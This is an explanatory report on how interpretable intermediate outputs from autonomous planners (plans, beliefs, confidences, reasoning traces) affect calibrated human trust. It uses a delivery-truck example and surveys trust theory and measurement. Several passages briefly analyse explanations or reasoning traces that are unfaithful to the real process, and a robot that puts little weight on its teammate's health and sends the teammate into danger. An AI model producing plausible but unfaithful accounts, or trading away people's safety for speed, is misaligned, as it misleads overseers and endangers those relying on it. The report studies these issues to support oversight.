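# How interpretable intermediate outputs shape human trust in autonomous systems

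## Trust, its components, and what an intermediate output is

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal someone gives it and chooses its own actions. Delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents built on language models are examples. Before it acts, such a system produces intermediate outputs, such as a reading of its surroundings, a forecast or a plan. These normally stay inside the machine, but a designer can also put them into a form people can read. The theory is that someone who sees the plan, or an estimate of how likely it is to fail, has better grounds for trusting the system or for stepping in. Researchers in robotics, human factors and human-computer interaction have tested that theory on many kinds of machine, and much of their vocabulary comes from older work on trust between people.

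*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a driverless truck that has to deliver doughnuts to a customer across a road network. A motorcycle gang on the same roads will steal the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. Sensors along the roads give some idea of where the gang is. At each decision point, the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. A human supervisor monitors the run but doesn't know the software in detail and can't steer the truck. The supervisor can only let the delivery proceed or cancel it before it starts.

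The doughnut example is a lighter version of an earlier problem. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, used an unmanned vehicle leading a VIP's convoy away from a hostile pursuer, with a supervisor who could approve or reject the planner's actions. In both versions, the supervisor sees a route drawn on a map. Whether the route is good depends on things the map leaves out, such as how precisely the sensors have located the pursuer, or whether the onboard computer had time to compare many routes or only a few.

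A capability is something the system can do internally. Israelsen and colleagues list perception, reasoning, learning, control and communication. The planner is the part that chooses a sequence of actions to reach the goal, and an intermediate output is any result the system produces before or while it acts. The main kinds are these:

- a plan, such as the list of turns from depot to customer;
- a belief about the surroundings, such as a 0.9 probability that the gang is on the northern road;
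- a predicted outcome, such as the share of simulated runs in which the doughnuts arrive;
- a confidence, meaning a number or phrase for how well the system is likely to do on the task;
- a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes on the way to its answer, which a designer may show in full or as a summary.

The truck would have a reasoning trace only if its planner were a language model, but almost any planner that handles uncertainty produces the other four outputs.

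### The delivery as a Markov decision process

Planners for problems like this one often use a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. An MDP includes a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities. For the truck, each state is one combination of the truck's location and the gang's location, and the actions are the five moves. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. After a left turn, for example, the truck will be on the left-hand road, but the gang may have moved to any of several places. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the truck got there.

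Finally there are rewards, numbers that encode what the user wants. Israelsen and colleagues give the truck −100 for every time step on the road, −1000 for being in the same place as the gang and +1000 for reaching the customer uncaught. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, where the total is

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

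with r₀, r₁ and so on standing for the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the short road takes five steps and a detour takes eight, with no discounting. If there is no gang, the short road earns 1000 − 500 = 500 and the detour earns 1000 − 800 = 200. Now suppose the gang may be waiting after the first two steps of the short road, and that a robbery ends the run with −200 − 1000 = −1200. If the chance of a robbery is p, the short road is worth 500 − 1700p on average, which beats the detour as long as p is below about 0.18. With a robbery set at −3000 instead of −1000, the planner would switch to the detour at about 0.08. Israelsen and colleagues say they chose their rewards arbitrarily, for illustration. A supervisor who considers robbery worse than the designer did will therefore disagree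 with some routes even when the software has worked perfectly, and won't be able to tell why from the route itself.

Finding the best policy exactly requires going through every state and action repeatedly until the values stop changing, which takes too long on a large network. Practical planners approximate instead, for instance with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures from the current state and gives better answers the longer it runs. The plan on the supervisor's screen may therefore be only the best one the computer found in the time it had.

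All of this assumes that the system can observe the full state. If the sensors cover only some roads and sometimes raise false alarms, the gang's location is uncertain and the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. (Israelsen and colleagues reserve that name for the case where the truck's own position is uncertain too, and use "mixed observability" when only the gang is hidden.) The planner now works from a belief, which is a probability for each place the gang might be, and updates it with every sensor reading. Suppose the gang is equally likely to be on the northern or the southern road, and a sensor on the northern road fires 80% of the time when the gang is there and 10% of the time when it is not. If the sensor fires, the probability for the northern road rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.45, or about 0.89. The planner can also choose actions that gather information.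 A roundabout route past several sensors takes longer but narrows down where the gang is, so it may be the best choice even if it looks like a mistake on the map.

### What trust consists of

The kind of trust that matters for the supervisor is a person's willingness to depend on a system after considering its characteristics. This shortens Israelsen and Ahmed's definition, and it is close to the one management researchers use for trust between colleagues. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. Vulnerability is essential to this definition because someone with nothing to lose has no need for trust.

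Mayer and colleagues named three characteristics that make a person worth trusting. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so people may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a lack of any of them can undermine trust. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

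Predictability is not on the list, and Mayer and colleagues argued against equating it with trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they stop bringing bad news. A truck that reliably drives into its work crew is also predictable without being trustworthy. Still, it would be odd to leave predictability out for machines, because a supervisor who cannot foresee what the truck will do has trouble knowing when to stop it.

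The older literature defined trust in many different ways. McKnight and Chervany reviewed sixty books and articles in *The Meanings of Trust* and found that thirty-six defined trust in more than one conceptual category, for example as both a personality trait and a belief about a particular person. Thirty described trust by attributes of the trusted party. These attributes fell into sixteen groups, with benevolence or caring mentioned more often (14 times) than competence (10). McKnight and Chervany thought some of this variation was natural, since a patient mostly needs a doctor to be competent, while a child depends more on a parent's benevolence.

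McKnight's later work with Chervany and others condensed the field's accounts of trust into four parts, which Israelsen and Ahmed adapted to machines. Disposition to trust is a person's general tendency to depend on such systems. Institution-based trust is the belief that surrounding arrangements, such as regulations, favour success. Trusting beliefs are beliefs about the particular system, such as that it is competent or predictable. Trusting intentions are the willingness to depend on that system even though one cannot control its every action. A supervisor might tend to rely on machines, know that an inspector has certified an autonomous truck, and believe that it plans well, yet still be unwilling to send it out tonight. *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* split the four parts into sixteen that a questionnaire can measure.

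The components of trust change at different speeds. According to Israelsen and Ahmed, disposition forms in childhood and lasts, whereas beliefs and intentions about a particular system fluctuate fastest. A display that a supervisor reads for half a minute can hardly change their disposition, but it might well change their beliefs and intentions. Israelsen and Ahmed targeted just three components: competence, predictability and situational normality. Situational normality is part of institution-based trust and concerns whether the system can be expected to succeed in the present situation. If fog has blinded half of a truck's sensors, a supervisor may think the truck as competent as ever and still be right to keep it in the depot. These three components seem sensible targets because a planner can compute something relevant to each, whereas it is much less clear what a planner could compute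 about its own benevolence.

Studies use different words for the same component, and sometimes file one component under another.

| Component | Other names and placements |
|---|---|
| Competence | Ability (Mayer and colleagues); also expertise or capability |
| Predictability | Consistency or reliability, which Mayer and colleagues count under integrity |
| Situational normality | Part of institution-based trust (Israelsen and Ahmed) |
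| Benevolence | Caring, concern (McKnight and Chervany); loyalty |
| Integrity | Honesty, character, value congruence |
| Disposition to trust | Propensity to trust (Mayer and colleagues) |

"Capability" is an awkward synonym for competence, because the same word also names an internal function such as perception or planning.

### Stated trust, reliance and calibration

People's stated trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it, which is what they do with it, such as following its advice, approving its route or leaving it in control. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) illustrates the difference with a patient and a doctor. The patient may trust the proposed treatment but be unable to pay for it, or may distrust it but take it because there is no other. Similarly, a supervisor with one truck and an impatient customer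 may approve a route despite distrusting it, so the approval is weak evidence of trust.

Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. Vereschak and colleagues use "reliance" for following a recommendation and "compliance" for asking for one, then swap the two meanings later in the same article. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes "perceived" from "demonstrated" trust, which roughly corresponds to the distinction between stated trust and reliance.

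The goal is calibrated trust, not simply more trust. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system performs well and low where it performs badly. The term comes from the automation researchers Lee and See. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Overtrust is confidence that the system does not warrant, and undertrust is the rejection of a system that is safe and reliable. Parasuraman and Riley, who studied automation in general, named the corresponding failures of behaviour. Misuse is over-reliance, as when a supervisor approves every route without reading it, and disuse is under-use, as when the supervisor holds back a truck that would have got through. Israelsen and Ahmed also keep Parasuraman and Riley's third term, abuse, for deploying a system where it should not be used.

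*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test bed that measures calibration while a system is running. It subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. If the difference stays within a chosen threshold, the person counts as well calibrated. A larger positive difference counts as overtrust, and a larger negative one as undertrust. Riskier settings call for a tighter threshold. This method requires both quantities to be on the same scale. For example, if a supervisor rates their trust in a truck as 5 out of 7, and the truck arrives in 80% of runs, it is not obvious whether the supervisor trusts it too much or too little.

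A deeper problem with overall scores is that they don't distinguish one run from another. A supervisor who correctly believes that the truck succeeds four times in five is perfectly calibrated on average, but that belief doesn't help them identify which run will fail. To do that, they need to tell good routes from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis therefore favour defining appropriate reliance as the ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Intermediate outputs should help with this because, unlike a track record, they can show what is different about a particular run, such as a sensor failure or a low predicted chance of arrival.

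Israelsen and Ahmed argue that designers should try to calibrate people's behaviour rather than their trust, because only behaviour is observable. They cite an experiment in which feedback about performance raised people's stated trust without a matching change in what they did. The argument is persuasive for people building a truck, but behaviour alone is much less useful for understanding why supervisors approve or reject routes, since the same approval can come from trust, haste or lack of an alternative.

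### How experimenters measure trust

The most thorough way to measure stated trust is a questionnaire with several items, often grouped into subscales that score components such as competence and integrity separately. The widely used Trust in Automation Scale has twelve items. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues tested it on current AI applications and produced a three-item short form. Scores on both versions changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system, which is different from actual reliance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that a newer scale for AI covers ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance. Subscales matter for intermediate outputs because a display might raise one component of trust while leaving another unchanged or lowering it. For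 example, a belief map full of uncertainty could make the truck look more predictable but less competent, and a single total score would hide both effects.

Many experimenters measure trust with a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?" Answering takes seconds, so they can ask it after every run and track how trust rises and falls. But they can't tell from the rating which component of trust the person had in mind.

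Researchers usually measure reliance as the share of the system's advice that a person follows. This measure can be very misleading on its own. If a system proposes 100 routes and 80 are sound, a supervisor who approves all 100 follows 100% of the advice and makes the right call 80 times. A supervisor who approves 75 of the sound routes and 5 of the bad ones follows only 80% of the advice but makes the right call 90 times. Counting the two kinds of error separately fixes this problem. Approving a bad route counts as over-reliance, and rejecting a sound one counts as under-reliance.

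Even then, agreement may be coincidence, because the supervisor might have chosen the same route unaided. Many experimenters therefore have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a procedure. It lets experimenters calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of initial decisions that people change after seeing the advice. They can also measure how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right reject bad advice. But the procedure is unrealistic. Vereschak and colleagues observe that recommendations rarely arrive after a decision in ordinary life, and the truck's supervisor does not draw a route before seeing the planner's.

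Raees and Papangelis also mention that advice can be correct while its explanation is wrong, or wrong while its explanation is correct. This matters for intermediate outputs because a supervisor might reject a sound route when the displayed reason makes no sense, an understandable decision that would usually be counted as an error.

When the machine is already moving, the person may have no discrete piece of advice to accept. Experimenters can then measure how much control the person leaves to the machine, for example the fraction of the drive during which they did not take over the wheel. This measure is the closest to how people depend on a vehicle in practice, but it is also affected by things other than trust, including boredom and a wish to drive.

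These experiments are hard to compare because they use different instruments and do not agree on what they are measuring. Vereschak and colleagues examined 83 papers, published from 2005 to the start of 2021, on people's trust in AI systems when the people kept the final decision. Only 22 of the papers (26.5%) defined trust, and they used eleven different definitions. The review concluded that experimenters do not commonly build a definition into their protocols, which can lead them to overclaim by reporting a finding about trust when they have measured confidence, distrust or reliance. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) found few software engineering papers with an explicit account of trust. In the human-robot studies covered by *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), only 20.6% used validated instruments.

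Of the papers Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, 32 used a multi-item questionnaire, and they used 21 different ones. Nineteen of the 32 altered an existing questionnaire, and Vereschak and colleagues found no validation of the changes. One of the most popular questionnaires contains five reverse-scored items, which arguably measure distrust, a separate attitude that can coexist with trust. Twenty-five papers recorded behaviour, but only four separated good advice from bad when they counted how often people followed it.

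The studies also handled vulnerability poorly. Vereschak and colleagues hold that trust requires vulnerability and positive expectations, and that it is an attitude rather than an act. Twelve of the studies put nothing at stake for the participants. Most of the quantitative ones used virtual stakes such as game points or a simulated crash, and in one simulated emergency evacuation the participants rated the scenario's credibility at 1.5 out of 7. A person who approves a bad route in such an experiment loses nothing real, so the rating they give afterwards may be closer to confidence than to trust.

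## How an assurance links a capability to a component of trust

Israelsen and Ahmed's survey sets out a theory of how a machine's inner workings affect what a person does with it. Its central concept is the assurance, a property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust in it. Despite the name, a warning that fog has blinded the truck's sensors is also an assurance, and it is useful if it leads the supervisor to cancel a delivery that would have failed.

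### The trust cycle

Israelsen and Ahmed describe a cycle. Suppose the truck's planner finds a route on which the doughnuts arrive in 90% of simulated runs. Planning is the capability, and the 90% on the supervisor's screen is the assurance. If this figure improves the supervisor's opinion of the planner, their trust has changed, which may lead them to approve the route. The truck then sets out, and how it drives gives the supervisor new evidence to use at the next delivery. In less restricted settings, people can do more than approve or cancel a route. They can also choose which jobs to give the machine, order it to plan again, or switch off its autonomy and drive it by remote control.

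The cycle can stall because people mostly learn what automation can do by relying on it, as *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, points out. Someone who distrusts it from the start may never use it, and so never find out that they were wrong. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow, as one operator tries the machine and comes to trust it while another keeps to manual control and trusts it less and less.

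How serious this is depends on the machine. People can check a system that highlights possible targets without acting on its suggestions, but they can't watch an automatic pump controller work unless they let it run the pump. Displaying the truck's plan makes the truck a little more like the target highlighter, because even a supervisor who cancels every delivery can compare the planned routes with the roads the gang used that night, and may start to trust the truck.

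### Naming an assurance by its source and target

In this theory, an assurance's name gives the capability it comes from and the component of trust the designer wants to change. A "planning-competence" assurance draws on the planner to change the user's view of whether the system can do the job. Israelsen and Ahmed's example of "motion-predictability" is a robot whose movements make its goal obvious. When setting a table, the robot might grip a plate from above with both hands to slide it, but from the side with one hand to remove it.

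Here are three pairs for the doughnut truck:

- Planning-competence: the screen shows that the planner compared 400 routes, and that the best has a 0.85 chance of success against 0.70 for the runner-up. A bare line on a map gives the supervisor much less reason to think the planner is any good.
- Perception-situational normality: the screen shows that seven of the twelve road sensors have returned nothing for ten minutes, which makes this a bad night for a delivery however good the planner is.
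- Motion-predictability: the truck slows and moves over well before a left turn. This comes too late for a supervisor who can only cancel beforehand, though it may help them foresee the truck's behaviour on later runs. Other drivers benefit immediately.

Pairing capabilities with components of trust in this way can reveal gaps. Israelsen and Ahmed ask whether anyone has developed a satisfactory assurance for the pairing of learning with situational normality. For the truck, such an assurance might be a notice that tonight's traffic is unlike anything in its training data. They also ask whether a technique for showing competence in perception would also work for learning.

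They admit, however, that capabilities and components of trust are not always easy to separate. The 0.85 comes from the planner, but the planner works from a belief that depends on the sensors. If the figure drops to 0.5, the supervisor can't tell whether the planner is poor or conditions that night are bad. Each pair is probably best treated as the designer's hypothesis about how a display will affect trust, which an experiment may contradict.

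### Hard and soft, single and combined, designed and accidental

Engineers already used "assurance" to mean structured evidence that a system meets its specification, such as a formal proof that the truck will never exceed a speed limit. Israelsen and Ahmed call this kind of evidence a hard assurance. Certifiers use hard assurances, but ordinary users seldom see them. The theory is about soft assurances, which are meant to change a user's trust.

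Hard evidence is difficult to produce for autonomous systems. University of Colorado Boulder's *User-Adaptive Assurances for Enhancing Trust*, which describes a project that included Ahmed, contrasts certifying a machine with licensing a person. Human operators are licensed after fairly sparse performance tests, because testing them in every scenario would cost too much and because examiners already have some trust in people that they don't have in machines.

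A hard assurance can also become a soft one. Israelsen and Ahmed describe a system by Raman and colleagues that accepts instructions in structured English. If the robot can satisfy them all, the software builds a controller guaranteed to do so. Otherwise, it reports which instructions conflict. A supervisor who told the truck to arrive in five minutes and avoid the northern road would learn that it can't do both.

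A component assurance describes one capability, such as sensor coverage. A composite assurance merges several into a single message, such as an overall confidence of 0.6. A composite is easier for a novice to read, but the supervisor can't tell from it what to do next. If fog is limiting the sensors, the supervisor should wait for it to lift, but if the planner ran out of time, the supervisor should let it run longer. Israelsen and Ahmed leave open whether a composite has the same effect as the sum of its parts.

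Explicit assurances are deliberate, while implicit ones are side effects of other design choices. For example, people may trust a robot less because it has old tyres or a large tool on the front, whatever its screen shows about the plan. A "telling" assurance is the same for everyone, while a "tutoring" assurance adapts to a user's experience and helps them learn when to trust. Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no research on tutoring assurances.

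### The seven classes

Most of the survey covers seven classes of assurance, ordered by how closely they are tied to the machine's operation, from most integral to most supplemental. Removing an integral assurance would change how the truck drives, while removing a supplemental one would change only what the supervisor sees.

| Class | Example for the truck | What the supervisor learns |
|---|---|---|
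| Value alignment | Rewards match the supervisor's priorities | Only what the driving reveals |
| Interpretable models | A readable decision tree chooses the turns | The rules behind the plan |
| Human-like behaviour | The truck edges towards a road before turning away | An intended or abandoned move |
| User interaction | The truck asks whether the gang is near the bridge | Where its belief is uncertain |
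| Self-assessment | The truck reports low confidence on an unfamiliar network | A confidence or predicted outcome |
| Information visualization | Shading on a map shows where the gang may be | A belief, plan or predicted outcome |
| User assessment | The screen shows speed and location | Raw measurements |

Designers have to plan integral assurances from the start but can add supplemental ones later. Israelsen and Ahmed consider supplemental assurances weaker because their effect depends on a person noticing and interpreting them. They warn designers not to expect the same results from both kinds.

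Value alignment means making the machine's goals match the user's. Let U_A(a, s) be the value the machine's program assigns to action a in state s, and U_H(a, s) the value the user would assign. If the two are nearly equal, the action that maximises one will usually maximise the other. In the earlier example, when the chance of robbery is between about 0.08 and 0.18, the truck takes the short road, but a supervisor who considers robbery three times as bad as the designer did would take the detour. Correcting the truck's rewards removes this disagreement, but the supervisor sees the improvement only in how the truck drives.

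Human-like behaviour and user interaction reveal a little more. Szafir and colleagues gave small drones turn signals and a pair of "eyes" that shifted with their heading, which helped people tell where the drones were going. Kaupp and Makarenko's navigation robot asked a person for information only when the expected value of the answer justified the interruption. Such a question also shows the user what the system is unsure about, as when a truck asks about the bridge.

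Interpretable models expose their rules. In Israelsen and Ahmed's example, the vehicle leading the VIP's convoy takes an unexpected turn, and the operator looks up the decision tree that chose it. From the branches, the operator learns that the vehicle wasn't equipped for the move the operator preferred. Huysmans and colleagues compared several formats and found that decision trees and tables tended to be the easiest to interpret. But these formats suit questions about a single case ("why this turn?") better than questions about the general pattern ("does the truck avoid bridges?").

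Self-assessment covers methods for working out and reporting a machine's own limits. Some estimate uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used an image classifier's errors on training images to predict its errors on new ones, so that it wouldn't fail without warning. Others reduce a complicated model to something readable. Aitken proposed a single score from −1 to 1 that combines five factors, though only two of them had formulas when Israelsen and Ahmed wrote. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) have since published a survey of self-assessment.

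Information visualization turns results into pictures. Chadalavada and colleagues had a robot project its path onto the floor in front of it. Hutchins and colleagues proposed a panel of indicators showing how uncertainty in the sensors and the planner would affect the mission, so the operator does not have to work out whether a noisy sensor matters. Israelsen and Ahmed separate this class from self-assessment because visualization mostly concerns results, not the machine's assessment of its own abilities. The distinction is not sharp, though, since they also cite the Hutchins panel as a way of communicating self-confidence.

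User assessment leaves the interpretation to the person. If the speedometer shows a high speed but the vehicle isn't moving, a trained operator can infer that its wheels are spinning and send help. This approach is easy to implement, but it assumes that users have similar experience, can build an adequate mental model of the machine, and will avoid biases such as overweighting recent events. It therefore suits a trained crew much better than the general public.

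### Interpretable processes and added explanations

Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable", though many researchers use the terms interchangeably. A process is interpretable if people can read the mechanism that produces the decision. An explanation is something a designer adds to make an unreadable process easier to understand, and it doesn't have to describe what the process did.

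If a decision tree chooses the truck's turns, a supervisor who reads the tree sees the cause of each turn, and an absurd rule in it is a fault in the truck. When a neural network chooses the turns and a separate program explains them, an explanation such as "left, because the gang is probably to the north" may be accurate or only plausible. If the explanation is absurd, the fault may be only in the program that wrote it. A sensible explanation of a bad decision is more dangerous, because it can keep the supervisor from noticing that the decision is bad.

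Interpretable models are not always less accurate. Their main drawback is the work of building them, since they often have to be made for one task and don't transfer well. Lee and See suggest that a simpler machine might be better overall even if it performs worse. Suppose an opaque planner completes 90 of 100 deliveries and loses ten to robbery, and the supervisor can't tell in advance which ten. A simpler planner completes only 85, but the supervisor understands it well enough to cancel ten of the fifteen runs that would be robbed and none of the others. The simpler planner results in five fewer deliveries and five fewer robberies. It is the better choice if a robbery costs more than a delivery is worth and a cancelled run costs nothing.

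The distinction is less clear in practice. A decision tree with ten thousand branches is the real process, but nobody can read it. Any useful summary is an added explanation, which may leave out the branch that mattered. A reasoning trace is also hard to classify. It looks like the process because the language model writes it before the answer, but separate tests are needed to show whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

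### Four links from process to behaviour

Israelsen and Ahmed connect capability, assurance, trust and behaviour with arrows but say little about what happens along each one. Dividing the path into four links helps explain this. The division is this report's own analysis and not part of their theory.

- Internal process to output: the planner's computation yields a result, such as a 0.62 chance of arrival.
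- Output to display: a designer turns the result into words, numbers or a picture.
- Display to belief: the supervisor sees it and concludes something about the truck or the night.
- Belief to behaviour: the supervisor approves or cancels.

An output can mislead by misrepresenting the process behind it, as an added explanation sometimes does, or by faithfully showing a process that rests on a bad model. For example, if the gang has bought faster motorcycles since the programmers set the transition probabilities, the truck will get through more often in simulation than on the road.

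A display can leave out important information from a good output. Suppose the planner's belief is 0.55 for the northern road and 0.45 for the southern one, but the map shows a single motorcycle icon in the north. The supervisor will reasonably think the south is safe. A better display can preserve the uncertainty. Lee and See report an experiment in which brightness indicated how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

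People may also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate display, or not look at it. Presentation can affect trust in ways unrelated to the system's quality. According to Lee and See, more realistic imagery made people trust a target-detection aid more and rely more on its cues, and pilots were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

Even a correct belief may not change what someone does. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that is based on beliefs and influences intentions, which lead to action only if circumstances allow. Operators may have no time to engage a machine they trust, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence can also affect reliance. In a study of a navigation aid, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own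 way.

Moderate losses at each link can add up to a large one. For example, of 100 routes that would end in robbery, the planner's output might register the danger in 80, and the display might convey it in 72. If the supervisor notices and understands the warning in 54 cases and cancels the delivery in 43, the other 57 deliveries go ahead, even though each link worked at least three quarters of the time.

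A rating of overall trust can't show where the losses occurred. To find out, experimenters would have to compare the output with a log of the computation, check what the display leaves out, ask people what they think it means, and record what they do.

### The delegation objection

All of these displays give the supervisor something to read, which may defeat the purpose of having an autonomous truck. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that if automation is to save people any mental work, they usually can't be aware of everything it is doing and why. For example, inspecting every simulated run could take a supervisor as much effort as planning the route.

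Miller's solution is to base transparency on delegation, and Israelsen and Ahmed apply this idea to trust. The user gives the machine an "intent frame" of goals, constraints and values, and the machine has to show whether it can do the task within that frame, but not exactly how. If the supervisor asks for arrival by eight o'clock with less than a 5% risk of robbery, the screen needs to report only whether the planner expects to meet both conditions. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller adds that explicit instructions give both sides a standard for judging trust and help direct attention, though they can't cover everything.

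Teaching people some things about a machine before the task begins can also reduce the burden. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that information given before an automated drive prevented a temporary drop in trust.

The reply seems right for routine deliveries, but it has two gaps. A report that the truck will meet the supervisor's conditions is an output of the planner, so a supervisor who doubts the planner has the same reason to doubt the report. They need something they can check independently, such as the sensor coverage or the assumed speed of the gang. The supervisor may also have information that the truck lacks. If they have just heard that the gang is at the bridge, they can see from a map of the truck's belief that its plan relies on a false assumption. Inner workings are worth showing when they allow such a check or correction, which most of the planner's computation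 does not.

### Other accounts of what to show

Lee and See sort information about automation by whether it describes performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. They advise designers to show the process by revealing intermediate results in a form operators can understand.

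These categories don't exactly match Israelsen and Ahmed's components of trust. Lee and See place predictability under performance, and their purpose category overlaps with situational normality, since a truck built for dry roads is outside its purpose in a flood. Lee and See's scheme is easier to apply to a screen because it doesn't require a guess about which belief will change, but without that guess a designer has less to test.

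The evidence in their review supports showing people the process. Small faults with unpredictable results reduced trust more than large, constant errors did, and people continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A supervisor who knows that the truck always underestimates its journey time by ten minutes can add ten minutes to its estimate.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, come closest to a list of intermediate outputs. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Their model has three matching levels of transparency:

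1. the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions, such as the truck's route;
2. its reasoning and constraints, such as a 0.9 probability that the gang is on the road it avoided;
3. its projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty, such as an 0.85 chance of arrival.

A display need not include every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough when time is short, which partly answers Miller's objection. They also accept that more information is likely to increase the operator's workload, although having the machine calculate the projections and combine them in one display can offset some of the increase.

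Since their goal is calibrated trust, they do not expect transparency always to raise trust. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes later simulation experiments in which operators performed better and rated the machines as more trustworthy when the machines were more transparent. Either good calibration or a persuasive display could produce higher ratings, so the improved performance is stronger evidence of calibration.

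Tate (2021) sets a stricter test in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. Tate holds that outputs that make a machine easier to understand are useful exactly when they improve appropriate reliance or increase stakeholders' confidence in assurance claims. These claims are part of an assurance case, which uses explicit arguments and evidence to show that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. An assurance case is much closer to a hard assurance than a soft one.

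By this standard, a map of the gang's likely location is worth having if it helps the supervisor cancel the right deliveries, or if a regulator's approval depends on it. Tate also objects to the metaphor of transparency, which suggests everyone would see the same thing through a clear enough window. The same explanation is unlikely to satisfy both a supervisor who wants to know about tonight's route and a regulator who wants evidence about thousands of routes.

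A test of transparency should require confidence to be justified, as Tate does elsewhere. In one of Tate's own examples, when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may well have reassured the public, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

The largest gap in Israelsen and Ahmed's theory is the lack of evidence of cause and effect. They list as an open question whether anyone can show that specific assurances cause specific behaviours, and they knew of no machine that adjusted its assurances after observing how users responded. Showing that an assurance causes a behaviour requires an experiment that keeps the machine and its mistakes the same, randomly varies the display, and records what people do. Even then, the result may not hold outside the laboratory. Tate cites AI systems for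 reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but, in clinical practice, raised costs without improving detection.

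## How a planner's results are turned into statements people can read

In earlier experiments, researchers often wrote the machine's explanations by hand, which is impractical for a planner that may face thousands of unforeseen situations. Two methods produce the statements automatically. One fills sentence templates with values from the planner's model. The other simulates the plan many times and summarizes the results as a score, which a designer can put into words.

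### Sentences from the planner's model

Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, describe a simulated robot that scouts a foreign town with a human teammate. The robot scans each of eight buildings for gunmen and for chemical or similar weapons before the teammate searches it, with or without protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear is fatal and sends the team back to the beginning, but the gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off.

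The robot can't observe the threats directly, so its planner uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner turns sensor readings into a belief, such as a 33% chance that a shop contains toxic chemicals. For each declaration the robot could make ("safe" or "dangerous"), the planner calculates the likely effects on the teammate's health and the time taken, then chooses the declaration with the highest expected reward. Wang and colleagues wrote templates for six parts of this process.

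| Part of the model | Example | Component of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." | Predictability |
| Belief | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." | Competence |
| Outcome likelihood | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" (without the gear) | Situational normality |
| Observation | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." | Competence |
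| Sensor model | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | Competence |
| Reward | The house is dangerous without gear, but the gear "will slow you down a little." | Benevolence |

Wang and colleagues link the belief and observation sentences to ability, and the reward sentence to benevolence. The other pairings are this report's inferences from the information each sentence gives the teammate. Every POMDP has these six parts, so the same method works for other robots, though someone has to write new wording for each job.

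The reward sentence is a partial example of what a planner could compute about its own benevolence. This robot's benevolence is the weight it puts on its teammate's health relative to time. If that weight is low enough, the robot will try to finish sooner by sending its teammate into buildings that may be dangerous. But the example sentence mentions danger and delay without giving either weight, so a robot that puts fairly little weight on its teammate's health could produce the same sentence.

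The sentences can also clash. "I think the doctor's office is safe" reports a choice, which depends on rewards as well as probabilities, though it sounds like a belief. Suppose a fatal injury delays the team by ten minutes and using the gear takes one. At a 33% risk, going in without gear delays the team by about 200 seconds on average, so a planner that minimises time should declare the office dangerous even though it is probably safe. The belief template would then report 33% confidence in that declaration, which would sound like a malfunction.

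Wang and colleagues acknowledge that probability and confidence are generally different, but they use one to approximate the other. The approximation is only as good as the sensor model. One version of their robot has a faulty camera that misses gunmen. The robot's confidence drops when another sensor contradicts the camera, which gives the teammate some warning. If no other sensor detects the gunmen, the reported confidence does not drop.

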